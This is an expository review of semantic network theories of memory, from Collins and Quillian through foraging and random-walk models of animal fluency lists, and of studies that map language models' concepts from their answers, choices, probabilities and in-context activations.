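Quillian designed a semantic network for a computer program meant to understand text. In 1969, Collins and Quillian tested it as a theory of human memory. Their network links "canary" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", and stores each property only at the most general level where it applies. It stores singing with "canary", flying with "bird" and having skin with "animal". In this theory, a person has to move up two levels, from "canary" to "animal", to confirm that a canary has skin.

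If each step up the hierarchy takes a fixed time, people should confirm "a canary can sing" fastest, "a canary can fly" more slowly and "a canary has skin" most slowly. Collins and Quillian found this order when people pressed a button to judge such sentences true or false, with each level adding roughly 75 milliseconds.

Other sentences did not fit. "A robin is a bird" and "an ostrich is a bird" both require one step, but people agree with the first faster. They also agree faster that a dog is an animal than that it is a mammal, although "mammal" should lie on the way to "animal". For sentences about properties, how strongly people associate the property with the animal predicted response times better than the number of levels did. People also take longer to reject a false sentence about related things, such as "a bat is a bird", than one about unrelated things.

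Collins and Loftus revised the theory in 1975, dropping the strict hierarchy and letting links differ in strength, so that "dog" could have a strong direct link to "animal". In their version, thinking of a concept activates it, and the activation spreads along its links, weakening as it goes. When someone reads "a robin is a bird", activation spreads from both concepts, and the person judges the sentence true or false once the paths that meet provide enough evidence. The revised theory accounts for the exceptions and explains why people recognise the word "nurse" faster just after reading "doctor".

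The revised theory is harder to refute, because a researcher can explain almost any fast answer by assuming a strong link. A rival theory by Smith, Shoben and Rips used no links. It described each concept as a list of properties and explained fast answers by the overlap between two lists. The edges in Collins and Loftus's network record relatedness, but they are also causal, since activating one concept activates its neighbours. Reaction times test only the combination of these two assumptions.

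Familiar words make the original theory difficult to test, because people have seen some pairs of words together far more often than others. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic therefore taught people invented categories. Reaction times fit a hierarchy in only one of their four experiments, in which people had memorised the category names in pairs. Apparently, people can store a hierarchy and reason their way up it, but they avoid doing so when possible.

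### Searching memory like a bush full of berries

When people list animals, they tend to name them in bursts. They might say "dog, cat, hamster", pause, and then say "lion, giraffe, zebra". Hills, Jones and Todd proposed in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory* (2012) that people search their memories the way animals search for food. A bird eating berries does best to leave a bush before it is bare, because the last few berries take too long to find.

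Biologists have a rule for when to leave, called the marginal value theorem. Let *g*(*t*) be the amount of food an animal finds by spending time *t* in a patch, and let *b* be the time it needs to find a new patch. Its overall rate is

*R* = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *b*)

This is highest when the current rate of finding food in the patch, *g*′(*t*), has fallen to *R*. For example, suppose it takes you 6 seconds to think of a new group of animals, and its members then come to mind after gaps of 2, 3, 5 and 9 seconds. If you always leave after one animal, you take an average of 8 seconds per animal. The average is 5.5 seconds if you leave after two, 5.3 after three, and 6.3 after four. Leaving after the third is best, because the next animal would take 9 seconds, which is longer than your average of 5.3.

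Hills and colleagues asked 141 students to type as many animals as they could in three minutes. The students listed 36.8 on average, or one every 4.9 seconds. The researchers sorted the animals into 22 categories that other psychologists had drawn up by hand, such as pets and African animals. The first animal in a new group took longer than the student's average time per animal, the second took much less, and the times then lengthened again. For 132 students, the time taken for the last animal before a switch to a new group did not differ significantly from their own average. For the other nine, it was shorter. This fits the theorem, although each student's list was so short that the test could easily miss a difference.

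The researchers also built a model of the search. They took the similarity between animals from BEAGLE, a program that represents each word by 1,000 numbers based on the words that appear near it in Wikipedia. Within a group, the model favours animals similar to the last one named. When it switches groups, it ignores similarity and favours common words, so it might go from "hamster" to "horse". With switches placed where the hand-made categories changed, this model fitted 85 of the 141 students better than one that always used both similarity and word frequency. With switches placed wherever similarity dipped, it fitted 131 better. The second result makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because finding a dip requires looking at the animal the model is about to predict.

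### The same pauses from a random walk

Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, obtained the same pattern from a model that includes no decision to leave a group of related animals. They built their network from an experiment in which people saw a word and wrote down what it brought to mind. The network has 5,018 words, including 165 animals that they could use. A simulated walker starts at "animal" and repeatedly follows a random link, and the model lists each animal only the first time the walker reaches it. Researchers have since collected the same kind of word associations from language models.

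The number of steps between first visits represents the pause between words. If the walker visits dog, cat, dog and mouse, it first reaches cat at step 2 and mouse at step 4, so the pause before "mouse" lasts two steps. Abbott and colleagues tried four versions of the walk. In two, the walker followed strong associations more often than weak ones, and in two it sometimes jumped back to "animal".

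| | Students | The four random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of animals named | 36.8 | 23.8 to 42.5 |
| First animal in a group | Slower than average | Slower than average |
| Second animal in a group | Faster than average | Faster than average |
| Last pause before a switch no different from own average | 132 of 141 | 138 to 140 of 141 |

The pauses arise because related animals have many links to one another and few to the rest. The walker stays among the pets for a while, and the more of them it names, the more steps it spends on animals it has already named. When it happens to reach the African animals, almost all are new. To check this explanation, Abbott and colleagues replaced the network with one that recorded only which animals belonged to the same group. A walker that mostly stayed within a group still produced the pattern. A walk based on BEAGLE's similarities did not,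 apparently because those similarities reflect the groups only weakly.

Hills and colleagues had also found that students who followed the theorem more closely named more animals. Each extra second of difference between a student's typical last pause and their overall average pause was associated with a list about five animals shorter. But all the random walks showed a similar relationship, including the BEAGLE walk, which lacked the pattern of pauses. Someone who names few animals has longer pauses of every kind, so the differences between those pauses tend to be larger too. The relationship is therefore poor evidence of a strategy.

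### Replies to the random walk

Jones, Hills and Todd's main objection in their reply, *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, is that the network already contains the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Saying "cat" when someone says "dog" is very similar to saying "cat" after "dog" in a list, and both require a search of memory. They compare this to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. A network built from the lists themselves would predict the lists perfectly without explaining how people produce them.

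The objection is a good one, but it does not make the pauses evidence for foraging. *Comparing models of semantic fluency* (Avery and Jones, 2018) describes a later study in which Nematzadeh and colleagues built a network from speech addressed to children, without word associations. A random walk on that network again produced the pattern.

Avery and Jones then ran both models on the same network, built from BEAGLE's similarities. Both models reproduced the pattern of pauses, though weakly. They then compared how well each model predicted the students' actual sequences, using a score that also penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The switching model scored 357 and the random walk 421. When every link had the same strength, the scores were 432 and 435, so most of the switching model's advantage depended on differences in link strength.

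This comparison favours foraging, but it may not have tested the random walk fairly. Abbott and colleagues' walker can return to an animal it has already named, without listing it again, and continue from there. The formula Avery and Jones used allows only a direct step from the last animal named or a jump back to "animal". Researchers are still pursuing both accounts. *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood* (2023) supports efficient search, while *Probabilistic modeling of the semantic fluency task with extended Markov networks* (2026) builds on random-walk models and tries to make them overfit less.

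### Three animals and two graphs

The same difficulty appears in a network of only three animals. Graph A links dog to wolf and dog to cat. Graph B has the same links plus one between wolf and cat. A walker moves along the links, choosing each available link with equal probability, and names each animal on its first visit.

| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders when the walker starts from dog | dog, wolf, cat (50%); dog, cat, wolf (50%) | dog, wolf, cat (50%); dog, cat, wolf (50%) |
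| Average steps between the second and third animals, starting from dog | 4 | 2 |
| Orders when the walker starts from wolf | wolf, dog, cat (100%) | wolf, dog, cat (50%); wolf, cat, dog (50%) |

If we always start the walker from dog, we can't work out which graph it is using from the order of the words, even with a million lists. In graph A, a walker that has gone from dog to wolf must pass through dog again to reach cat, but it doesn't list dog a second time. If we start it from wolf, a single list of "wolf, cat, dog" rules out graph A. A long run of "wolf, dog, cat" makes graph B increasingly unlikely.

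Timing also distinguishes the graphs if we know how long each step takes. In graph A, the walk from wolf to cat takes 2 steps half the time, 4 steps a quarter of the time, 6 steps an eighth of the time, and so on. In graph B, it takes half as many steps (1, 2, 3 and so on) with the same probabilities. So if each step on graph B takes twice as long once the walker has named two animals, the two graphs produce the same lists with the same pauses whenever the walk starts from dog.

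### Anderson's argument

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that this kind of compensation is almost always possible. Psychologists were then debating whether people store mental images in a form like pictures or like statements. Anderson replied that a representation predicts nothing until someone specifies the processes that use it. Behaviour can therefore test a representation and its processes only together.

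The proof is short. Suppose that in one theory a process *T* changes an internal state, and a process *D* turns the result into a response. Take any other representation that preserves the same distinctions, and let *f* translate states of the original into it. Now define new processes:

*T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹ and *D*\* = *D* ∘ *f*⁻¹

Read from right to left, *T*\* translates the new state back into the original form, applies the original process and translates the result forward again. *D*\* translates the new state back and then gives the original response. Both theories predict the same response to every stimulus, and the same reaction times if the translations are fast enough to keep pace with the original process.

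Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. People take longer when the letter is tilted further, which seems to suggest that they rotate a mental picture. A theory based on statements could also predict these delays, by treating the tilt as a number that changes in small steps. It would not need the roundabout translation that the proof uses.

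The proof also applies to the three animals. If the walker on graph B ignores the link between wolf and cat, it behaves like the walker on graph A from every starting point. Most people would then say that it is really using graph A. Anderson largely accepts this response, writing that the difference between two such theories becomes almost meaningless. On this view, behaviour can establish facts about the mind, but only those that all the equivalent theories share.

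### What else can narrow the choice

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, the paper rejected the assumption that each state in one theory has a counterpart in the other, and argued that representations can affect performance.

Reaction times are useful if a theory has to keep its assumptions about speed the same across tasks. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn, another participant in the imagery debate, thought the relative difficulty of different tasks was the main evidence for choosing between such theories. A walker on graph B that starts from dog can match the pauses by slowing down after two animals. But that rule fails when the walker starts from wolf, so a supporter of graph B would need another rule for that case.

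Someone can always add the extra rule, but doing so makes the theory less simple. Anderson agreed that too many such additions would count against a theory. He also thought efficiency might help people choose between theories, because a good system tends to store information in a form that makes its most common tasks easy. Some experiments suggested that people compare complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones but take longer to compare longer pieces of text. To explain this with a single kind of representation, one would have to assume that the brain slows down needlessly when it compares words. Anderson thought such evidence might show whether people have one kind of representation or several, but not what the representations are like.

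Brain recordings could provide stronger evidence. Anderson accepted that direct observation would settle the question, but in 1978 nobody could do anything close to that. Researchers can now record concept cells. If a patient's "dog" cell fired again between the words "wolf" and "cat", that would suggest the patient had returned to "dog" without saying it, though finding such a cell would take a lot of luck.

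### Recovering a known network from lists

Before trusting a network inferred from someone's lists, a researcher can simulate lists from a known network and check whether the method recovers it. The simplest method draws an edge, called a transition edge, between any two animals that appear next to each other. These edges can badly misrepresent the links in memory. If every list from graph A starts with dog, then wolf and cat are next to each other in every list, but dog is next to each of them in only half. The strongest edge would therefore join wolf and cat, which graph A does not link.

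Varying the starting point helps. If the walker on graph A is equally likely to start from any of the three animals, wolf and cat appear next to each other in a third of the lists, and each linked pair does in five-sixths. The simplest method still has a 98% chance of drawing the false edge between wolf and cat after ten lists. In graph B, every pair appears together in two-thirds of the lists. Given enough data, we could therefore recover both graphs by keeping only the pairs that appear together in more than half the lists, but we can choose that cut-off only because we already know the graphs.

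*U-INVITE*, by Zemla, Kenett and colleagues (2016), instead accounts for the silent returns. It looks for the network on which a first-visit random walk is most likely to produce a person's lists. For five lists that all read "wolf, dog, cat", the probability is 1 under graph A and 1/32 under graph B, so the method would choose A. For lists that start with "dog", the probabilities are equal, so it could not choose between the two graphs.

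In simulations published in 2018, Zemla and Austerweil found that this method recovers networks with few errors from a moderate number of lists. With enough data, it is guaranteed to find the true network, but only if memory works like the random walk that the method assumes. The simulations used that walk to generate the lists, so they did not test how well the method works when people forage instead.

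Researchers have simulated related tasks, in which people give word associations or rate how related two words are. The simulations suggest that estimates of a network's overall properties, such as how densely connected it is, can be strongly biased, and that the bias depends on the task. Comparisons between people who did the same task can still be accurate if the researchers use enough varied words.

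Such comparisons matter in medicine. *Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data* (Zemla, 2022) uses Alzheimer's disease to illustrate what the order of words in people's lists might add to the usual word count. Suppose a patient jumps between unrelated animals more often than a healthy person does. The disease may have weakened the links between related animals, or it may have left the links intact but made it harder for the patient to stay within a group. In both cases, a method that assumes everyone searches the same way will infer a network for the patient that differs from the healthy person's.

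## Maps of ChatGPT's concepts drawn from its answers

Researchers have mapped the concepts of ChatGPT and similar systems from their answers, without looking inside them. They can do this because a language model will answer millions of questions, whereas a person can list animals for only a few minutes at a time. Some researchers ask the system for all the information it can give, while others fit a mathematical model to a huge number of small choices the system makes.

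### Asking for everything

Albrecht, a data visualisation designer, argues in *Artificial Worldviews* that we can get to know ChatGPT as we get to know people, by talking with it. A few conversations give only anecdotes, but in Albrecht's view systematic questioning can map the system's structures.

Albrecht first asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, for a table of the categories of all its knowledge. Six such requests, at different randomness settings, produced 31 fields, such as mathematics and sports, and 425 subfields. A program then asked GPT-3.5 for the most important people and objects in each subfield, and for things related to them. Edges in the resulting map connect things that GPT-3.5 listed as related. Politics is close to the social sciences on the map because GPT-3.5 listed many connections between them, while mathematics is far from sports.

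Albrecht also made a map for "power" instead of "knowledge".

| | Knowledge | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 31 | 55 |
| Subfields | 425 | 746 |
| People, objects and other items | 7,880 | 12,904 |
| Related things | 24,416 | 15,397 |
| Named most often | Rachel Carson, Jane Goodall, Aristotle | Nelson Mandela, the Internet, Mahatma Gandhi |

Surprisingly, Rachel Carson, who wrote the environmental book *Silent Spring*, ranked first. Albrecht (2024), in a paper also called *Artificial Worldviews*, asks whether Carson's research spreads unusually well across fields or whether OpenAI had adjusted the model to favour such people. The counting method may explain much of her rank. Carson came up 73 times in 1,764 requests, and every subfield counted equally, so someone fairly relevant to many subfields outranks someone who dominates a few. If GPT-3.5 had divided nature and the environment into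 fewer subfields, Carson might have ranked lower even if the model's information about her had been the same.

Anyone would give different answers about power than about knowledge, so the difference between the two maps is not a fault. Albrecht would have had to ask for the same thing in several ways to find out how much depends on wording alone. The first request also specified at least 30 rows, so the 31 fields are poor evidence of how many the model distinguishes. One of GPT-3.5's answers even included a note that its categories were "randomly chosen".

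The maps show whom ChatGPT tended to name and whom it left out, which matters to its users and was one of Albrecht's main interests. But they are weak evidence about how the model stores anything, because a model with a stored hierarchy of fields could produce these lists, and so could one that makes up a new hierarchy for each request. *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (2023), which also built concept hierarchies from GPT-3.5's answers, notes that their accuracy is hard to judge because there is no ground truth. Those hierarchies were also biased towards the West, especially the United States.

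### Changing the hero of a story

*ChatGPT tells stories about XP-708-DQ* looks for ChatGPT's categories without asking for them. Benzon gave ChatGPT a fairy tale about Princess Aurora and a dragon, then asked for a similar story about XP-708-DQ. Replacing Aurora with a prince named Henry changed little else in the story, but replacing her with XP-708-DQ changed much of it. When Benzon made the hero a giant chocolate milkshake, the dragon became an erupting volcano whose heat melted everything in its path.

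*The structuralist aesthetics of ChatGPT* (2023) compares this experiment to the work of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who compared myths to find which of their elements change together. Lévi-Strauss had only the finished myths, whereas Benzon could change one element and see what else changed. Changing a single name can alter most of a story, which suggests that the kind of hero affects the kind of villain. But Benzon changed the input and not an internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has a category such as "things that melt". ChatGPT may only have learned which characters and dangers tend to appear together.

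### A shadow that is and is not concrete

In computer science, an ontology describes what kinds of things exist and how they are related. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, looked for the most general categories in ChatGPT 3.5's answers. When they asked which categories it used, it listed some from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones it applied elsewhere. So they asked it, for example, how a monkey differs from a hammer. ChatGPT answered that a monkey is a living organism and a hammer is an inanimate object, and they used these categories in further questions.

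They kept only categories that ChatGPT used consistently across differently worded questions. The top category is "entity", which divides into abstract and concrete entities. Concrete entities divide into objects and occurrences, and objects divide into natural and artificial ones. Each edge means "is a kind of", so it is a relatedness edge with a direction and a label. Much of this would be familiar to philosophers. The distinction between living and non-living things, for example, goes back to Aristotle.

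Other answers were unstable. ChatGPT classified a shadow as a concrete entity in one conversation and gave the opposite answer to the same question in another. It also said that national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, then that a flag is physical and not abstract. Without randomness, ChatGPT would repeat its answer to an identical question, but small changes in wording could still reverse it. Köhler and Neuhaus say that most answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded, but they give no percentage. They selected categories for consistency, which partly explains why the final hierarchy is stable.

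They also argue that crediting ChatGPT with any conception of the world would be a mistake. Their ontology describes the things its texts presuppose. On that reading, contradictions about shadows are a property of the texts and can be explained without finding a "shadow" node inside the model.

### Choosing the odd one out

Open-ended answers are hard to compare, so psychologists often show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the first two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead.

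To turn these choices into a map, researchers give each object a vector, whose numbers a program will adjust. They measure the similarity of objects *i* and *j* by **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ (multiply number by number, then add). The probability that someone pairs *i* with *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

P(*i*, *j*) = exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)]

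Suppose dog and wolf have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to violin. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of pairing dog with wolf is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 0.79. The other two pairs each have a probability of about 0.11. The program adjusts all the vectors until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The choices depend only on similarities, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the similarities. The table shows one set of vectors for the three objects before and after a 45-degree rotation.

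| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Wolf | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Violin | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 1) |
| Similarity of dog and wolf | 2 | 2 |
| Similarity of either to violin | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all the numbers, ignoring minus signs | 4.24 | 6 |

Before the vectors are rotated, we could label the first number in each "animal" and the second "musical instrument". Afterwards neither label fits, but the rotated vectors predict exactly the same choices as the originals. This is a simple case of Anderson's argument that behaviour cannot distinguish between equivalent representations.

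Researchers choose between the versions by adding constraints. SPoSE, a common method, forbids negative numbers, which rules out the second version because of the violin's −1. It also penalises the sum in the last row, which favours vectors with many zeros. These constraints are reasonable if each number stands for a property that an object either lacks or has to some degree, such as being edible. But the readable axes then come partly from the method, not just from the choices.

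### Sixty-six dimensions

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 1,854 everyday objects. The researchers put 4.7 million of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets to ChatGPT-3.5, which read short descriptions of the objects, and to Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw photographs. For comparison, they used 4.7 million human choices from an earlier study with 12,340 participants.

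| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated highest possible accuracy | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices. No method could predict all of them, because both models and people sometimes answer differently when they see the same triplet again. The models' vectors had 66 numbers, or dimensions, because the earlier study had found 66 for people, so the equal number is not a discovery about the models. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions.

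Du and colleagues could describe most dimensions with a single label, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". They also ran the fitting program 20 more times from random starting values. For ChatGPT, 37 of the 66 dimensions reappeared with an average correlation above 0.9, so those 37 are unlikely to be accidents of one run. But every run used the same constraints, so this doesn't show that the model itself uses these dimensions.

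People had dimensions for red, white and black that ChatGPT lacked, while ChatGPT had separate ones for frozen treats and hot drinks. ChatGPT read general descriptions of the objects, whereas people saw particular photographs, so the missing dimensions don't prove that a model trained on text has no usable information about colour. Du and colleagues report that ChatGPT's choices become more like people's when the descriptions are of the photographs themselves. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a different method, comparing ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on language resembled people less on properties tied to the senses and movement.

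### The comparison with brain scans

Du and colleagues then compared the vectors with brain scans of four people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. For each small region of the brain, they checked whether photographs with similar vectors also produced similar patterns of activity. ChatGPT's vectors matched the brain activity about 60% as well as vectors from human choices did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they used the vectors to predict the activity of each point in the scan, ChatGPT's did 90% as well as the human ones and Gemini's almost 100%. The agreement was clearest in regions that respond to scenes, bodies and faces.

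However, neither model had judged the photographs used in the scanner, so Du and colleagues used CLIP, an AI system that links images to text, to give each photograph a vector. CLIP may therefore explain some of the match with the brain, but probably not all of it, because Gemini's vectors matched several brain regions better than vectors built from CLIP alone. Even a perfect match would show only that the model and the brain treat the same objects as similar, which they could do by different processes.

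For two open models, the researchers could also compare the map built from the model's choices with one built from its activations. The similarities in the two maps correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's choice map was much closer to the human map than its activation map was (0.70 against 0.42). The activations came from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, so they leave out later parts that may contribute to the choices. Still, a map of a model's choices can resemble the human map and differ considerably from a map of the model's activations.

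*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to 77 open models, with 35,000 judgements from each. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses ratings of 766 words instead. Larger models matched people more closely, but the improvement varied across aspects of meaning.

### Does the map change with the task?

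If a model has one underlying organisation of concepts, different tasks should reveal roughly the same map. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. People either listed features of each thing, chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, or rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The researchers made a map from each task and calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by the distances on another. They then gave GPT-3 the same three tasks.

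| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Less than half |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Less than half |

The human maps agreed even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and Americans gave the other answers years later. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people use a common conceptual core in every task, and that GPT-3 may not.

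The table is weaker evidence for that contrast than it seems. Both of GPT-3's low scores involve ratings, and its ratings agreed poorly with human ones (51%), while its feature lists agreed well (89%). GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human maps mainly separated living from non-living things, so much of their agreement may come from one easy distinction. Even so, GPT-3's results on its two better tasks agreed less with each other than people's results on the same tasks did.

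Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this three-task test on models from 2025 or 2026. Related studies still find that results depend on the task. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested predictions about people rather than similarity between objects. GPT-4o had to predict people's behaviour in two imaginary settings, where each action in one had a counterpart in the other. Its predictions resembled human reasoning noticeably less in the second setting.

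*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports measurements from inside language models, which indicate that a concept's representation changes with context but the relations among its versions stay consistent. This could reconcile stable concepts with changing answers, because the maps drawn from a model's answers could differ between tasks and still be related in an orderly way.

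### Word associations compared with activations

In 2024, Abramski and others published a collection of word associations from three language models. Linking each word to the responses it prompted gives a network of transition edges. Such networks overlap with human ones, but each model's network differs from them in its own way.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such associations reveal which words a model represents similarly. The study used 5,000 common nouns and eight open models, most of them released in 2024. In one task, each model gave five associations for a noun, repeated 126 times per noun. In the other, it was given a noun and chose the two most closely related words from a list of 16, with the lists arranged so that every noun was compared with every other. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total.

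The researchers counted two words as similar if they drew similar responses. "Dog" and "wolf" might both lead to "howl", for example, even if neither leads to the other. This turns the transition edges into relatedness edges. The researchers then compared these with the similarity of the words' activation vectors. The average correlation was 0.43 for choices from a list and 0.18 for free associations.

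The gap shows that the task strongly affects how much of the internal structure a researcher can recover. The model may still organise its concepts the same way when it associates freely. Free responses can be any word, so the responses to two related words may hardly overlap, which makes the resulting similarities noisy. By contrast, the choices from lists cover every pair of nouns evenly.

Other models' activations predicted a model's internal similarities better than either task did. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the internal similarities of seven models, the average correlated at 0.74 with those of the model they had left out. In a test on new words, similarities from other models and from standard language tools accounted for 56.9% of the variation in a model's internal similarities. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%. So the answers contain information about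 that particular model, but most of what an outsider could work out about its internal similarities is common to language models in general.

These are still correlations. To test for causation, Schiekiera and colleagues propose changing particular activations and checking whether the map drawn from the model's answers changes as predicted.

### Patterns in the probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities contain far more information than the word it produces. In this invented example, each of three prompts has a score for each of three possible continuations. The scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, shifted so that each row adds up to zero.

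| Prompt | barks | howls | sings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| The wolf | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| The husky | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The husky's row is the average of the other two. The table therefore has rank 2, meaning that two rows are enough to rebuild it. If the pattern holds for other continuations, we can calculate the husky's score for "runs" without giving the model the husky prompt.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built much larger tables, with up to 10,000 prompts and continuations of many tokens. They found that low-rank tables are good approximations of those from a wide range of models. For OLMo-7b, an open model, they tried ranks from 5 to 500. The approximation error fell in a regular pattern as the rank increased, and this pattern stayed almost the same as the tables grew. A random table of the same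 size would not behave like this. The structure is absent at the start of training but appears early in training.

They also used the pattern to generate text. They expressed a prompt as a weighted mixture of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and gave only the unrelated prompts to a smaller model, OLMo-1b. By combining the resulting scores with the same weights, they produced coherent continuations of the original prompt. The probabilities they obtained were closer to OLMo-1b's real ones than those of partly trained versions of the model.

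The low rank means that a fairly short vector φ(*h*) for each prompt *h*, and another ψ(*f*) for each continuation *f*, are enough to approximate the scores:

log P(*f* | *h*) ≈ φ(*h*)·ψ(*f*)

This is a real regularity in the model's behaviour, but the numbers in these vectors have no labels. They are even less uniquely determined than the vectors in the odd-one-out task. Doubling the first number for every prompt and halving it for every continuation leaves all the scores the same, but changes which prompts lie close together. To treat the dimensions as concepts, a researcher would again have to add constraints or look inside the model.

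Golowich and colleagues also prove that a much simpler machine can produce any set of probabilities whose table has exactly low rank. The machine keeps a short list of numbers and updates it by a fixed linear rule for each token it reads. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes low-rank models and these machines as essentially equivalent. Real models have low rank only approximately. But if a model's table had exactly low rank, someone who saw only its probabilities could not tell whether they came from a transformer or from this simpler machine, which has no attention layers.

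## A hidden graph learned by people and by a language model

Nobody could check the maps of ChatGPT's knowledge against a correct answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a graph, teaching it to a person or a model, and then looking for it in the brain or the network. Two experiments with almost the same design did this, one with people and one with language models. In both, the researchers placed familiar things on the graph at random, so ordinary knowledge about those things could not produce the graph.

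### Pictures in a scanner

In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) placed 12 pictures of objects on a graph and showed them one at a time to 23 people. Each picture was a graph neighbour of the one before it. The participants saw about 1,600 pictures and only had to press a button to show whether each one was in its normal or mirrored orientation. Nobody told them about the graph, and none reported noticing one.

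The next day, they lay in a brain scanner and saw seven of the objects in random order. Every object now followed every other equally often, so any trace of the graph had to come from memory.

A scanner cannot pick out concept cells, so Garvert and colleagues used repetition suppression. When someone sees the same object twice in a row, the brain responds less strongly the second time. If two different objects activate overlapping groups of neurons, seeing the first should also weaken the response to the second, and more overlap should weaken it more. If this assumption about overlap is right, the size of the second response indicates how similarly the brain represents the two objects.

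The entorhinal cortex responded least to an object when the previous object was its neighbour on the graph, more when the previous object was two links away, and most when it was three links away. Across the region as a whole, the responses at all three distances differed significantly from one another. At one location, which the researchers had chosen from an earlier study, the responses at one and two links did not differ significantly.

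Garvert and colleagues then treated the responses at that location as distances and used a program to arrange the seven objects on a flat sheet to match them. The distances on the sheet correlated with the number of links between objects at 0.65. Only 0.28% of the possible ways to join seven objects with seven links would have matched as well or better. The responses were averaged over all 23 people, so the arrangement is not a map of any one person's memory.

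The participants had seen some neighbouring pairs more often in one order than the other. The signal followed the average of the two directions, so the recovered edges represent relatedness rather than order, even though people learned them from transitions.

### Words in a prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a graph. Their main examples were a grid of 16 words, a ring of 10 and a honeycomb of 30. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words from a random walk on the graph (or, for the ring, random pairs of neighbours) and had it predict the next word. They found similar results with two other Llama models and two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

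To look for the graph, the researchers averaged each word's activation vectors over the most recent part of the text. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the words along the first two. With enough text, the plot looked like the grid or ring. For one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in the plot of an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

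Park and colleagues also measured how well the activations matched the graph with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖²

Here **h**ᵢ is the average vector for word *i*, and the sum covers all linked pairs. The energy is low when linked words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly, and the model needed more text to reach this point when the graph was larger.

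The amount of text this took varied between models. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) describes a reproduction in which, after roughly 1,000 words, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid neighbours of the current word a total probability of about 90%. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four other models on a 16-word grid. When the models simply continued the walk, their activations matched the grid best after between 100 and 850 words.

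Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week and placed them on a ring. The first two components of the model's activations still showed the normal week, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. The activations thus contained two graphs with the same nodes but different edges. The model's predictions followed the normal order at first and then switched to the new one, so after the switch they matched the less prominent graph.

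### How averaging neighbours draws a map

Park and colleagues suggested that the model first works out the graph and then uses it to predict the next word. The ICLR Blogposts article offers a simpler explanation, based on two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the representation of the word after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird" when "apple" appears again. In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" before is a valid next word, so the model can make this prediction without working out the graph.

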